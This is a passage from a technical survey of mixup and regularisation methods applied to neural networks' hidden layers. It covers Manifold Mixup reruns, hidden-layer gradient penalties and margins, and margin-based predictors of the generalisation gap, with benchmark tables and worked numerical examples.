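
### Mixing the true factors

The argument for hidden mixing assumes that a straight line in latent space passes through meaningful intermediate cases. Verma and colleagues tested an ideal version of this on images that a program drew from known factors, such as a digit's angle. They blended the factors rather than the images and drew a new image from the result. Averaging a digit at −60° with the same digit at 60° gives an upright digit, whereas input mixup would overlay the two tilted digits.

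In tasks A and B, the network had to tell digits tilted one way from digits tilted the other. It trained on angles between −70° and −50° for one class and between 50° and 80° for the other, and was tested on angles between −50° and 50°. In task C, the network had to tell a 1 from a 7 at angles missing from training.

| Task | No mixup | Input mixup | Mixing the true factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: test angles −30° to −10°, and 10° to 30° | 1.6% | 0.0% | 94.77% |
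| B: test angles −30° to −20°, and −10° to 30° | 21.25% | 18.40% | 84.02% |
| C: 1 or 7, at −30° to 30° | 63.05% | 66.09% | 99.06% |

Mixing the factors fills the gap in the training data with realistic images at the test angles. Input mixup improved the likelihood in all three tasks but barely helped accuracy.

Task B shows that mixup can fail even with perfect factors. The two classes' training angles average −60° and 65°, so mixup places the boundary halfway between them, at 2.5°. The true boundary lies between −20° and −10°. Test angles from −10° to 2.5° should therefore get the wrong label, and they make up 31% of one class. If the two classes are equally common, the predicted accuracy is about 84%, almost exactly what was observed. Blending labels still means assuming where one class turns into another, and that assumption can be wrong even in a better space.

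Verma and colleagues present this as an illustration, and they do not claim that networks learn such factors.

### Reruns and benchmarks

Faramarzi, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *PatchUp*, repeated the main comparison. Verma was one of the researchers, so the rerun isn't fully independent. Here is the reduction in test error from using Manifold Mixup instead of input mixup, in percentage points:

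| Dataset | Network | Original experiments | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet34 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The sign is the same everywhere, but four of the six gains are less than 60% of their original size.

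Their own method, PatchUp, also works mostly on hidden representations. It picks blocks of neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer's output and either swaps them between two images or blends them. With PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-100, swapping gave an error of 19.12%, compared with 21.40% for Manifold Mixup. With ResNet101 on TinyImageNet, blending gave 38.68%, compared with 44.54% for Manifold Mixup. How two hidden representations are combined can therefore matter more than the choice between input and hidden space. In the same rerun, Puzzle Mix, which combines the most informative regions of two images in pixel space, also beat Manifold Mixup with PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-100, giving an error of 20.65%.

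Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison in *OpenMixup*. They trained classifiers with 16 mixing methods in one codebase, searched over α for each method, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows some of the test accuracies.

| Dataset | Network | Epochs | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 800 | 95.50% | 96.62% | 96.71% |
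| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 800 | 78.04% | 79.12% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-50 | 400 | 80.24% | 82.54% | 82.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-50 | 1,200 | 81.32% | 81.77% | 83.28% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt-50 | 400 | 65.04% | 66.36% | 67.30% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 300 | 77.35% | 78.44% | 78.21% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 300 | 78.91% | 80.60% | 80.64% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 79.22% | 80.88% | 80.57% |

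On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Manifold Mixup is usually about one percentage point more accurate than input mixup. For ResNeXt-50, the gap widens between 400 and 1,200 epochs because input mixup gets worse while Manifold Mixup keeps improving.

Manifold Mixup's advantage disappears on ImageNet. Across nine combinations of residual network and training length, its largest lead was 0.05 points and its largest deficit 0.29. One possible reason is that ImageNet networks overfit less, so a second regulariser adds little. ResNet-18 lost a little accuracy on ImageNet with either kind of mixing.

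The evidence for vision transformers is limited. In their main results, Li, Wang and colleagues report 78.03% accuracy for DeiT-S on ImageNet with Manifold Mixup, against 77.72% with input mixup, but they leave the Manifold Mixup entry for that network blank in the more detailed appendix.

Mixing also improved GANs only slightly. When Verma and colleagues applied it to the discriminator of a CIFAR-10 GAN, the FID was 21.9 without mixing, 21.4 with input mixing and 21.2 with mixing at the input and hidden layers. The standard deviations were about 0.5.

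### Blending in a generative model's latent space

A classifier's hidden layers keep the information used for classification, and a blend of two hidden representations has no corresponding image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a different latent space. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (Mangla, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a VAE in a method called VarMixup. The method encodes two images, averages their vectors with weights λ and 1 − λ, decodes the result, and trains an ordinary classifier on the decoded image with the mixed label.

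They tested ResNet-34 on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 69.29% | 64.5% | 47.3% |
| Input mixup | 95.5% | 74.74% | 76.8% | 52.13% |
| Input mixup on VAE reconstructions | 89.88% | 74.27% | 62.24% | 43.54% |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.2% | 72.54% | 75.3% | 41.42% |
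| VarMixup | 93.91% | 82.57% | 73.2% | 52.57% |
| Input mixup and VarMixup at random | 94.1% | 83.36% | 75.3% | 54.36% |

VarMixup improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by nearly eight points over input mixup but lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it gains only 0.4 points on corrupted images and loses 3.6 on clean ones. The classifiers in the third row, which trained on pixel blends of images passed through the VAE, did no better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than plain input mixup. So the CIFAR-10 gain comes from blending in the latent space, not from the VAE's slight changes to the images.

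Mangla and colleagues found that VarMixup's images were further from the training images than input mixup's, as measured by FID. They suspect that this distance makes the classifier robust, whereas the usual explanation for such a gain is that latent blends look more like real images.

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Manifold Mixup was almost 11 percentage points less accurate than input mixup and 6 points less accurate than ordinary training. The order was the same for WideResNet-28-10, but the gaps were smaller. These networks trained for 150 epochs with the Adam optimiser, far fewer than the 1,200 epochs with which Manifold Mixup did best, so its tolerance of rotation and shearing may not carry over to noise and blur.

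### What input mixup does to hidden clusters

Input mixup also changes hidden representations, although it does not blend them. The last hidden layer of a network trained normally for a long time tends towards neural collapse, where each class shrinks to nearly a single point and the class points spread out at equal angles. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) studied how mixup alters this arrangement in a wide residual network and a vision transformer on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

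Blends of two images of the same class landed near that class's point for every value of λ. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the class boundary, with equal blends near the middle. In a network trained without mixup, the same blends were scattered between the classes. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the blends lay on straight lines between the class points, as direct averages of the hidden representations would.

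Fisher and colleagues also blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images and followed each blend through the layers of the transformer. They suggest that input mixup makes the earlier layers behave somewhat as if they had been trained with Manifold Mixup. If so, input mixup alone already provides much of the benefit of mixing hidden representations. The evidence is a plot of two pairs of images, so it is only suggestive.

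The results of a face recognition experiment are less clear. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct training photographs from a trained network. They measured cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, in the layer before the output of a ResNet-152.

| Training | Distance within a person's images | Distance between people |
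|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Input mixup | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Input mixup made the clusters looser and moved them closer together, while label smoothing did the reverse. This agrees with the MNIST measurements, where input mixup shrank the classes without flattening them. It may also be consistent with the tight clusters that Fisher and colleagues plotted, because their plots show only the directions that the final layer uses to separate three classes, and a class can be compact in those directions but spread out in others. The network with looser clusters was only slightly less accurate (94.64% against 96.39%), and the reconstruction attack's success rate fell from 85.93% to 10.93%.

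### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use hidden mixing mostly where labelled data are scarce or where blending the raw inputs makes no sense. *Data-Efficient Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for Unimproved Roads* (2025) describes a system that learns to label each point in a 3D laser scan from only 37 labelled scans. It blends the feature vectors of different points before the final classifier, to discourage sharp class boundaries. *AeroMELD* (2026) applies the idea to regression. The model compresses a population of airborne particles into a latent vector. Training blends two such vectors and also blends the physical quantities the model must predict from them.

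Mixup for text always mixes embeddings. *inversedMixup* (2026) describes a method that blends the embeddings of two sentences and has a language model write out the sentence that the blend represents. The researchers read these sentences and found manifold intrusion at every mixing ratio, with some blends belonging entirely to one of the two original classes and others to neither. Mixing in a latent space had therefore not eliminated the problem. Replacing the mixed label with a single label chosen by the language model improved the results.

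Mixing hidden representations raises a practical problem in networks with several parallel paths. In a U-Net, a common design for outlining objects in medical scans, skip connections carry early features past the middle of the network. If training blends only the features on the main path, later layers receive blended features from that path and unblended ones from the skip connections, while the label is blended. Simeth, Madhavan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Prostate Cancer Segmentation for Multi-Domain Generalization*, trained two networks with parallel paths to outline prostate tumours on one make of scanner and tested them on others. Their score is 100 for a perfect outline and 50 for one about as close to the expert's as a second expert's would be.

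| Mixing | MRRN | UNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| Input only | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Main path only | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| All parallel paths | 38.6 | 39.4 |

On MRRN, mixing only the main path was nine points worse than mixing the input. Mixing every path closed most of that gap but did not significantly beat input mixup on this score. On UNet++, it beat input mixup by 2.8 points. The best setting for MRRN again applied mixup at both the input and hidden layers, in this case two near the middle of the network.

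## Gradient penalties on hidden layers

Manifold Mixup blends images in the hidden layers rather than in pixel space. In 2017 Varga and colleagues suggested applying gradient penalties to hidden layers too. Gu and Rigazio in 2014, and Sokolić and colleagues in 2017, had already penalised the Jacobians of individual layers, mainly because the Jacobian of the whole network is slow to compute.

A hidden-layer gradient penalty limits how much the network's output changes when a hidden representation changes, so it constrains all the later layers together. A penalty on a layer's own Jacobian limits only how much that layer's output changes when its input changes.

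### Rescaling a layer

Because the scale of a hidden representation is arbitrary, a network can reduce a hidden-layer gradient penalty without changing the function it computes. In a network with one input, one hidden unit h = ReLU(3x), and output f = 2h, multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves f unchanged, because a ReLU unit with ten times the input gives ten times the output. The gradient of f with respect to h, however, falls from 2 to 0.2 wherever the unit is active.

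| Quantity, at x = 1 | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | h = ReLU(3x) | h = ReLU(30x) |
| Output | f = 2h | f = 0.2h |
| Slope of f with respect to x | 6 | 6 |
| Slope of f with respect to h | 2 | 0.2 |
| Squared slope with respect to h | 4 | 0.04 |
| Size of h times slope with respect to h | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the two layers' squared slopes | 13 | 900.04 |

Multiplying a hidden layer's output h by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten reduces a penalty on the squared slope with respect to h a hundredfold, but makes the classifier no smoother. Gradient descent can make this change because it lowers the penalty without raising the loss. Weight decay resists the change when it increases the sum of the squared weights.

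One remedy is to multiply the gradient by the size of the representation, which gives 6 in both networks. Another is to add a normalisation layer, which rescales the activations to a standard size, so larger weights before it no longer enlarge the representation. This remedy is less exact because normalisation layers usually include a learned gain that can still grow.

A penalty on each layer's own Jacobian does not have this loophole. In the example, rescaling raises the penalty from 13 to 900, and no rescaling can bring it below 12, twice the slope of the whole network. Varga and colleagues note more generally that in a fully connected ReLU network, the sum of the squared weights can bound the input gradient from above.

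### A bound that uses the training data

Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma came to hidden-layer gradients from generalisation theory. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's test error, computed from the training data and the weights. Older bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of all the weight matrices. This product grows exponentially with depth and, like the product of Lipschitz constants in the opening section, can far exceed the network's real sensitivity.

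Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, which they first circulated in 2019, replace this product with measurements on the training images. For a network that classifies every training image correctly, the main part of their simplified bound is

test error ≲ (σ/γ + r³σ²) · t · (weight term) / √n.

Here n is the number of training images and r is the number of weight matrices. Over the training images, t is the largest norm of any image or hidden representation, σ is the largest norm of any Jacobian between two layers, and γ is the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. The bound assumes that t and σ are each at least 1. The weight term adds the layers' norms instead of multiplying them, so the whole bound grows polynomially with depth. The bound also contains the product of t and σ, which is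 consistent with the remedy of multiplying the gradient by the size of the representation.

The difficulty in the proof is that the standard tools need a set of functions chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Wei and Ma therefore alter the loss. Suppose the original loss z lies between 0 and 1. The altered loss is

z̃ = 1 + (z − 1) · (product of switches),

with one switch for the norm of each hidden representation and one for each Jacobian between two layers. A switch equals 1 while its quantity is within a set limit, and it falls steadily to 0 as the quantity goes from the limit to twice the limit. On the training images every switch is 1, so the two losses agree. Elsewhere z̃ is at least as large as z, so a bound on the altered test loss also covers the original one. The altered loss is smooth with respect to every hidden layer, even on inputs far from the training data, because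 it flattens to 1 wherever the network becomes too steep.

The simplified bound is far too loose to predict an error rate. With 16 weight matrices, r³ is 4,096, while √n is about 224 for CIFAR-10, so the right-hand side is at least 18. The bound is still useful for identifying which quantities to control. Wei and Ma measured the leading ones, hidden norm times output gradient divided by γ, on a 16-layer wide residual network. The largest values on the training set were much higher without batch normalisation.

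### Penalising the margin's gradient

This led Wei and Ma to a penalty of the kind that Varga and colleagues had in mind. Let m be the right class's logit minus the highest other logit, and let J_i be the derivative of m with respect to the hidden representation at layer i. They add to the cross-entropy loss

λ · Σ ‖J_i‖², counting only layers where ‖J_i‖² is at least 0.1.

Because m is a single number, one backward pass gives all the J_i. The penalty is applied after normalisation layers and at the end of each residual block, so that normalisation controls the size of the representation and the penalty controls the gradient. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10 for the 16-layer wide residual network.

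| Setting | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, batch normalisation | 4.43% | not reported |
| Low learning rate (0.01), batch normalisation | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation, batch normalisation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 6.20% | 5.57% |

The penalty helps in all three settings where Wei and Ma tried it, and it helps most without augmentation. But they chose the low learning rate and the lack of augmentation because networks generalise poorly under those conditions, and none of the penalised networks matched the standard one. The comparison also doesn't include a penalty on the pixels, so it does not show that penalising the hidden layers works better than penalising the pixels.

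### Perturbing every layer at once

In a follow-up, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, define a margin that involves all layers together. They add a perturbation δ_i at each layer, scaled by the size of the previous layer's output:

h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i · ‖h_{i−1}‖.

The all-layer margin of an image is the smallest total size, √(Σ‖δ_i‖²), of perturbations δ_i, one at each layer, that make the network misclassify the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary margin. The all-layer margin gives a bound on test error that is roughly the sum of the layers' complexities, divided by √n, times the root mean square of 1/margin over the n training images. Unlike the earlier bound, this one has no separate terms for Jacobians, and its proof is much shorter.

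The scaling prevents weight rescaling from increasing the margin indefinitely. If the first layer's weights grow tenfold and the second layer's shrink tenfold, the network tolerates a δ₁ ten times larger but a δ₂ only one-tenth as large.

The training method, all-layer margin optimisation (AMO), works like adversarial training, but it perturbs the hidden layers instead of the pixels:

1. Run a batch through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbations, which all start at zero.
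2. Move each perturbation a small step, 0.01 times its gradient, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Run the batch again with the perturbations in place, and update the weights to lower this higher loss.

AMO scales each perturbation by the layer's own output rather than the previous layer's, so rescaling has no effect on it at all. To first order, step 3 is ordinary training plus the term

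0.005 · Σ ‖h_i‖² · ‖∂L/∂h_i‖².

AMO is close to a hidden-layer gradient penalty that accounts for the size of the representation, and it avoids second derivatives. Like the loss-gradient penalty on pixels, this penalty shrinks as the network fits an image.

The following test errors are for a 28-layer wide residual network. Each is the lowest error that one training run reached.

| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | Tuned dropout | AMO |
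|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.82% | 3.52% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 8.28% | – | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | – | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 18.85% | 18.77% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 30.04% | – | 24.67% |

Unlike the margin-gradient penalty, AMO also improved results in the standard setting. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, it gained 0.82 points, about twice the best gain that Varga and colleagues got from a penalty on pixels, though with a different network and baseline. AMO's result is the best here for a hidden-layer method, but input mixup, which blends pixels, gained more on both datasets in its original experiments with this architecture.

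Wei and Ma also added hidden-layer perturbations to adversarial training, which already perturbs the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the error under a 50-step attack fell from 45.47% to 42.38%. Both runs used the same pixel perturbations, so the comparison measures what perturbing the hidden layers adds to an input-space method. However, Wei and Ma tuned the batch size, learning rate and weight decay for their version, which may account for some of the difference.

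### Margins at the input and at hidden layers

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, applied one method at both places. They train a network to keep each image at least a distance γ from the decision boundary, measured at any chosen set of layers. The exact distance is too expensive to compute, so they approximate it as if the network were linear near the image:

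distance ≈ (logit of the right class − logit of another class) / ‖difference between the two logits' gradients‖.

If the logits of two classes differ by 2 and the difference between their gradients has norm 4, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. With a margin of γ = 1, a correctly classified image at that distance adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the loss. Taking the gradients with respect to a hidden representation gives the estimated distance at that layer.

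The rescaling problem returns here, since a representation ten times larger gives distances ten times larger at that layer, and the loss has no term to correct for this. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues also treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. Training then raises the gap between the logits, with more weight on images where the network is flat, but does not directly make the network flatter. On MNIST this shortcut made almost no difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average distance at the input was still larger with the new loss, at about 100 compared with about 70 for cross-entropy.

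With the full training set, the wider margins did not improve accuracy on ordinary test images. The new loss and cross-entropy both reached 99.4% on MNIST, around 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. The new loss did better when labels were corrupted or training data was scarce. It raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4% on MNIST with 80% of the training labels corrupted, by about 3.7 points on MNIST with 68 training images, and by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 1% or 5% of the data.

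On MNIST they also trained one set of networks with a margin only at the input and another with margins at all the hidden layers and the output. The second set did better with noisy labels, with little data and against adversarial images, even though adversarial attacks change the input, where the first set had its margin. Among these penalties, this is the most direct evidence for the 2017 objection. It is limited to one easy dataset, and the second set had margins at several layers instead of one, so the margin's location is not the only difference.

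### DREG

In a larger comparison, *DREG*, Martnishn (June 2026) trained 960 small fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers, one for each combination of four activation functions, six regularisers, eight datasets and five random seeds. The datasets covered handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings, written reviews, wine quality and income, and some had corrupted labels or inputs.

DREG's penalty is the average over the layers of

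Σ φ′(z_i)² · ‖W_i‖²,

where z_i is the input to unit i's activation function, φ′ is that function's slope there and W_i is the unit's row of weights. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian. With ReLU the slope is 0 or 1, so the penalty becomes weight decay on the units that are switched on. It does not involve the gradient of the output with respect to a hidden representation, so it is a descendant of the layer-wise penalties of 2014 and 2017 rather than the penalty that Varga and colleagues proposed. It does penalise stretching that later layers undo. For the two layers in the opening section that cancel each other's stretching, DREG's penalty is 100, compared with 2 if neither layer stretched anything.

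| Regulariser | Clean datasets | Corrupted datasets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREG | 77.61% | 75.19% | 76.70% |
| Dropout | 77.56% | 74.86% | 76.55% |
| Spectral normalisation | 77.11% | 75.30% | 76.43% |
| Weight decay | 77.47% | 74.55% | 76.37% |
| Input gradient penalty | 77.41% | 74.61% | 76.36% |
| None | 77.39% | 74.42% | 76.27% |

DREG beat the input gradient penalty by 0.34 points. In a paired test over the 32 combinations of activation and dataset, it was significantly better than no regulariser (p < 0.001), the input gradient penalty (p = 0.003) and weight decay (p = 0.031), but its advantage over dropout (p = 0.19) and spectral normalisation (p = 0.18) was not significant.

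The results favour DREG in particular, but they do not support Martnishn's conclusion that layer-wise methods, meaning DREG and spectral normalisation, outperform the others. Dropout, which Martnishn does not count as layer-wise, beat spectral normalisation overall, and on clean data spectral normalisation did worse than no regulariser. Relative to the average of the other methods, DREG gained 1.29 points on MNIST with 40% of the labels corrupted and at most 0.44 on any other dataset, so corrupted MNIST accounts for about half of its average gain. Martnishn attributes the pattern to scarce data, but DREG gained nothing on the Yelp reviews, which had only 5,600 training examples.

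The input gradient penalty also differs from DREG's in more than the layer it acts on. It used the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the network fits its data, while DREG's penalty has no factor that depends on the error. Part of the 0.34-point difference may therefore come from the choice of derivative rather than the layer. DREG used one fixed strength throughout, so the study does not show how the two penalties would compare at their best settings.

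### Transformers and learned latent spaces

DREG was not tested on the architectures in wide use today, and Martnishn says it is not clear how to extend the method to residual networks or transformers. In a transformer, a self-attention layer replaces each element of a sequence, such as a patch of an image, with a weighted average over all the elements. A softmax computes the weights from the elements, and the resulting layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

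Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bounded the sensitivity of an attention layer at a given input. One factor in their bound depends on how the weights are spread, and it is at most

p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. The factor is 0.5 when two patches share the attention equally, 0.02 when one patch takes 99% and a second takes the rest, and 0.01 when a hundred patches share it equally. Attention is thus most sensitive when it is torn between two patches. Their regulariser, JaSMin, penalises this factor in every layer. They report that it reduces the Jacobian norm of the whole vision transformer and improves its resistance to adversarial images on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Pushing the factor towards zero has a cost, because the gradients that train the attention weights vanish there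 too. The gains are in robustness to changed pixels, so they do not settle whether penalties inside a transformer improve its accuracy on ordinary images. Luo and colleagues, reviewing the field in July 2026, still list limiting a transformer's Lipschitz constant as an open problem.

Another line of work penalises gradients in a latent space that a separate model has learned. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, study classifiers that rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but not afterwards. Their method, SITAR, trains a variational autoencoder and a classifier on its latent vector z. It adds random noise to z and penalises the change in the classifier's output. For small noise, the average penalty is approximately

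α² · Σ v_j² · ‖∂f/∂z_j‖²,

where α sets the noise level and v_j scales the noise on coordinate j. This is a hidden-layer gradient penalty with an adjustable metric. The autoencoder's own loss pulls each coordinate towards a standard normal distribution, which leaves less room for rescaling.

SITAR sets v_j to the absolute correlation between coordinate j and the label, on the assumption that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than real features do. Pal and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of training images and contradicted it in 90% of test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 27.3% accuracy on the test images, and SITAR reached 71.5%. Equal noise on every latent coordinate did not help, so the gain depended on choosing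 which directions to flatten.

That choice can be wrong, since a real feature may also correlate strongly with the label. When colour carried no information, SITAR was about four points less accurate than ordinary training (69.9% against 73.8%). Pal and colleagues also applied SITAR to the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs of birds, where the background is the shortcut. Accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.3%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.1%. A method that gives more weight to difficult training images did almost as well on the worst group (86.7%) and slightly better on average (93.3%).

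## Input margins and hidden margins as predictors of generalisation

Researchers can also test the 2017 objection without changing training. They take many trained networks, measure how far each network's training images lie from its decision boundary, and check whether that distance predicts test accuracy. If distance in pixel space predicts accuracy worse than distance at a hidden layer, that is evidence that pixel distance is the wrong measure.

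### Estimating a margin

Most of this work estimates an image's margin, its distance to the decision boundary, with the one-step formula that Elsayed and colleagues used for training:

margin = (z_a − z_b) / ‖∇z_a − ∇z_b‖,

where z_a is the logit of the right class and z_b is the highest of the other logits. For an input margin the gradients are with respect to the pixels, and for a hidden margin they are with respect to a hidden representation.

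Suppose an image has two pixel values, the logits differ by 2, and the difference between their gradients is (0.1, 4). The length of that vector is about 4, so the input margin is about 0.5.

A network can enlarge its hidden margins by rescaling a layer, so they need a correction. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) divides each margin by the square root of the summed variances of the layer's units over the training images. If a layer has two units with variances 9 and 16, the divisor is 5, and a margin of 10 becomes 2. Making the activations ten times larger raises the margin to 100 and the divisor to 50, so the result is still 2.

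### Predicting the gap from four layers

Jiang and colleagues trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and 32-layer residual networks on both CIFAR-10 (216 networks) and CIFAR-100 (324 networks). Within each group they varied settings such as width, weight decay, normalisation and data augmentation, so the generalisation gaps ranged from 1 to 35 points for the nine-layer networks and from 1 to 75 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

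For each network, they measured the margins of the training images at the input and at three hidden layers. They summarised each layer's margins with five numbers (the median, the two quartiles, and two values marking the ends of the distribution) and took the logarithm of each. They then used linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from the resulting 20 numbers. They fitted the regression on 90% of the networks, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

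The table shows the R² on the held-out networks. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average gap every time.

| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| First hidden layer only | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
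| Third hidden layer only | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Input and all three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10 the input margin is the weakest single predictor in both groups, and for residual networks it is useless. On CIFAR-100 it predicts better than the margins at two of the three hidden layers. The best hidden layer is the deepest of the three on CIFAR-10 and the shallowest on CIFAR-100, so the most predictive hidden layer depends on the dataset.

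Using four layers instead of one makes the biggest difference. For the residual networks on CIFAR-10, the regression scores at most 0.33 with any single layer and 0.81 with all four. The four-layer regression uses 20 numbers instead of 5, but it is tested on networks that were not used to fit it, which limits how much it can gain by overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues also tried an older estimate of the input margin that uses the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels. On the held-out networks it predicted worse than guessing the average in all three groups. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm tracks the generalisation gap, but they studied fully connected networks that fitted their training images almost perfectly. Some of Jiang and colleagues' networks did not, because they were trained with strong weight decay to lower training accuracy and so produce small gaps.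 The regression may therefore be partly detecting underfitting.

### The prediction contest of 2020

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set up a contest for which they trained 550 networks until each had fitted its training set almost perfectly. The networks are divided into eight groups, called tasks. Those within a task share a dataset and a basic design but differ in settings such as depth, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Since training accuracy is nearly the same for all the networks, ranking them by generalisation gap amounts to ranking them by test accuracy.

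Contestants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. They could tune their code on four tasks, but four hidden tasks decided the winner.

The contest scored each submitted measure by how much its ranking of two networks revealed about their ranking by true generalisation gap, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything). The organisers compared only networks that shared the values of two settings, such as depth and batch size. They computed the score for every choice of two settings and kept the lowest result. A measure that only detects a network's depth would therefore score near zero.

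The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their measure is the product of two numbers. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the spread of the hidden representations within classes by the distance between classes, so tighter and better separated classes give a lower index. If one class has representations at 0 and 2 and another at 10 and 12, each class has a spread of 1 around its centre and the centres are 10 apart, so the index is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

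The second is the network's error rate on mixup samples. The networks had not trained with mixup, so they would all do badly on blends of different classes. Natekar and Sharma therefore blended only pairs of training images with the same label, in equal parts, and counted how often the network gave the blend a different label. They argue that this also detects networks that memorised wrong labels, since a blend that includes a wrongly labelled image is likely to be misclassified.

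The product scored 43.99, 12.59, 9.24 and 25.86 on the four hidden tasks. Its average of 22.9 won the competition but was far below 100, and the same measure scored 0.00 on the CIFAR-10 task that contestants could download.

The measure mixes the two spaces, because it computes the index on a hidden layer but blends the inputs in pixel space. Natekar and Sharma report that blending inputs predicted the gap better than blending hidden representations, but the evidence for this is thin. Input blends scored 22.75 and hidden blends 12.11 on the downloadable SVHN task, but they scored 0.00 and 2.24 on the CIFAR-10 task, and the hidden blends were made only at the first convolutional layer. The index was also sensitive to the layer used. On CIFAR-10, it scored 1.76 at the first layer and 25.22 at the third from last. Natekar and Sharma used the first layer when they did not know the architecture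 in advance.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) plots accuracy against blending strength instead of measuring it only at an equal blend. Two networks can have about the same accuracy on equal blends even though one loses accuracy faster as blending increases, and that network had the larger generalisation gap. The best measure built from these curves averaged 24.2 on the four hidden tasks, slightly above the winners.

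### Input margins along the main directions of the data

Plain input margins predicted generalisation poorly on the contest networks. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, think this is because of the direction in which the margin is measured. Almost every image has a decision boundary very close by, but usually in a direction along which real images hardly vary, such as the brightness of the black border around an MNIST digit. Test images don't differ from training images in that way, so the distance to that boundary doesn't help predict test accuracy.

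Their remedy is the constrained margin, which allows the image to move only along the first few principal components of the training set. These are the perpendicular directions along which the training images vary most. The formula becomes

constrained margin = (z_a − z_b) / ‖(∇z_a − ∇z_b)Pᵀ‖,

where the rows of P are the chosen components. In the earlier example, suppose the images vary mostly along the first pixel, so that only the first direction is allowed. The gradient difference shrinks from (0.1, 4) to 0.1, and the margin grows from 0.5 to 2/0.1 = 20.

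Two networks can rank in opposite orders by plain margin and by constrained margin. Suppose a second network has the same logit difference of 2 as the first but a gradient difference of (0.5, 0.5). Its plain margin is 2.8, compared with 0.5 for the first network, but its constrained margin is 4, compared with 20.

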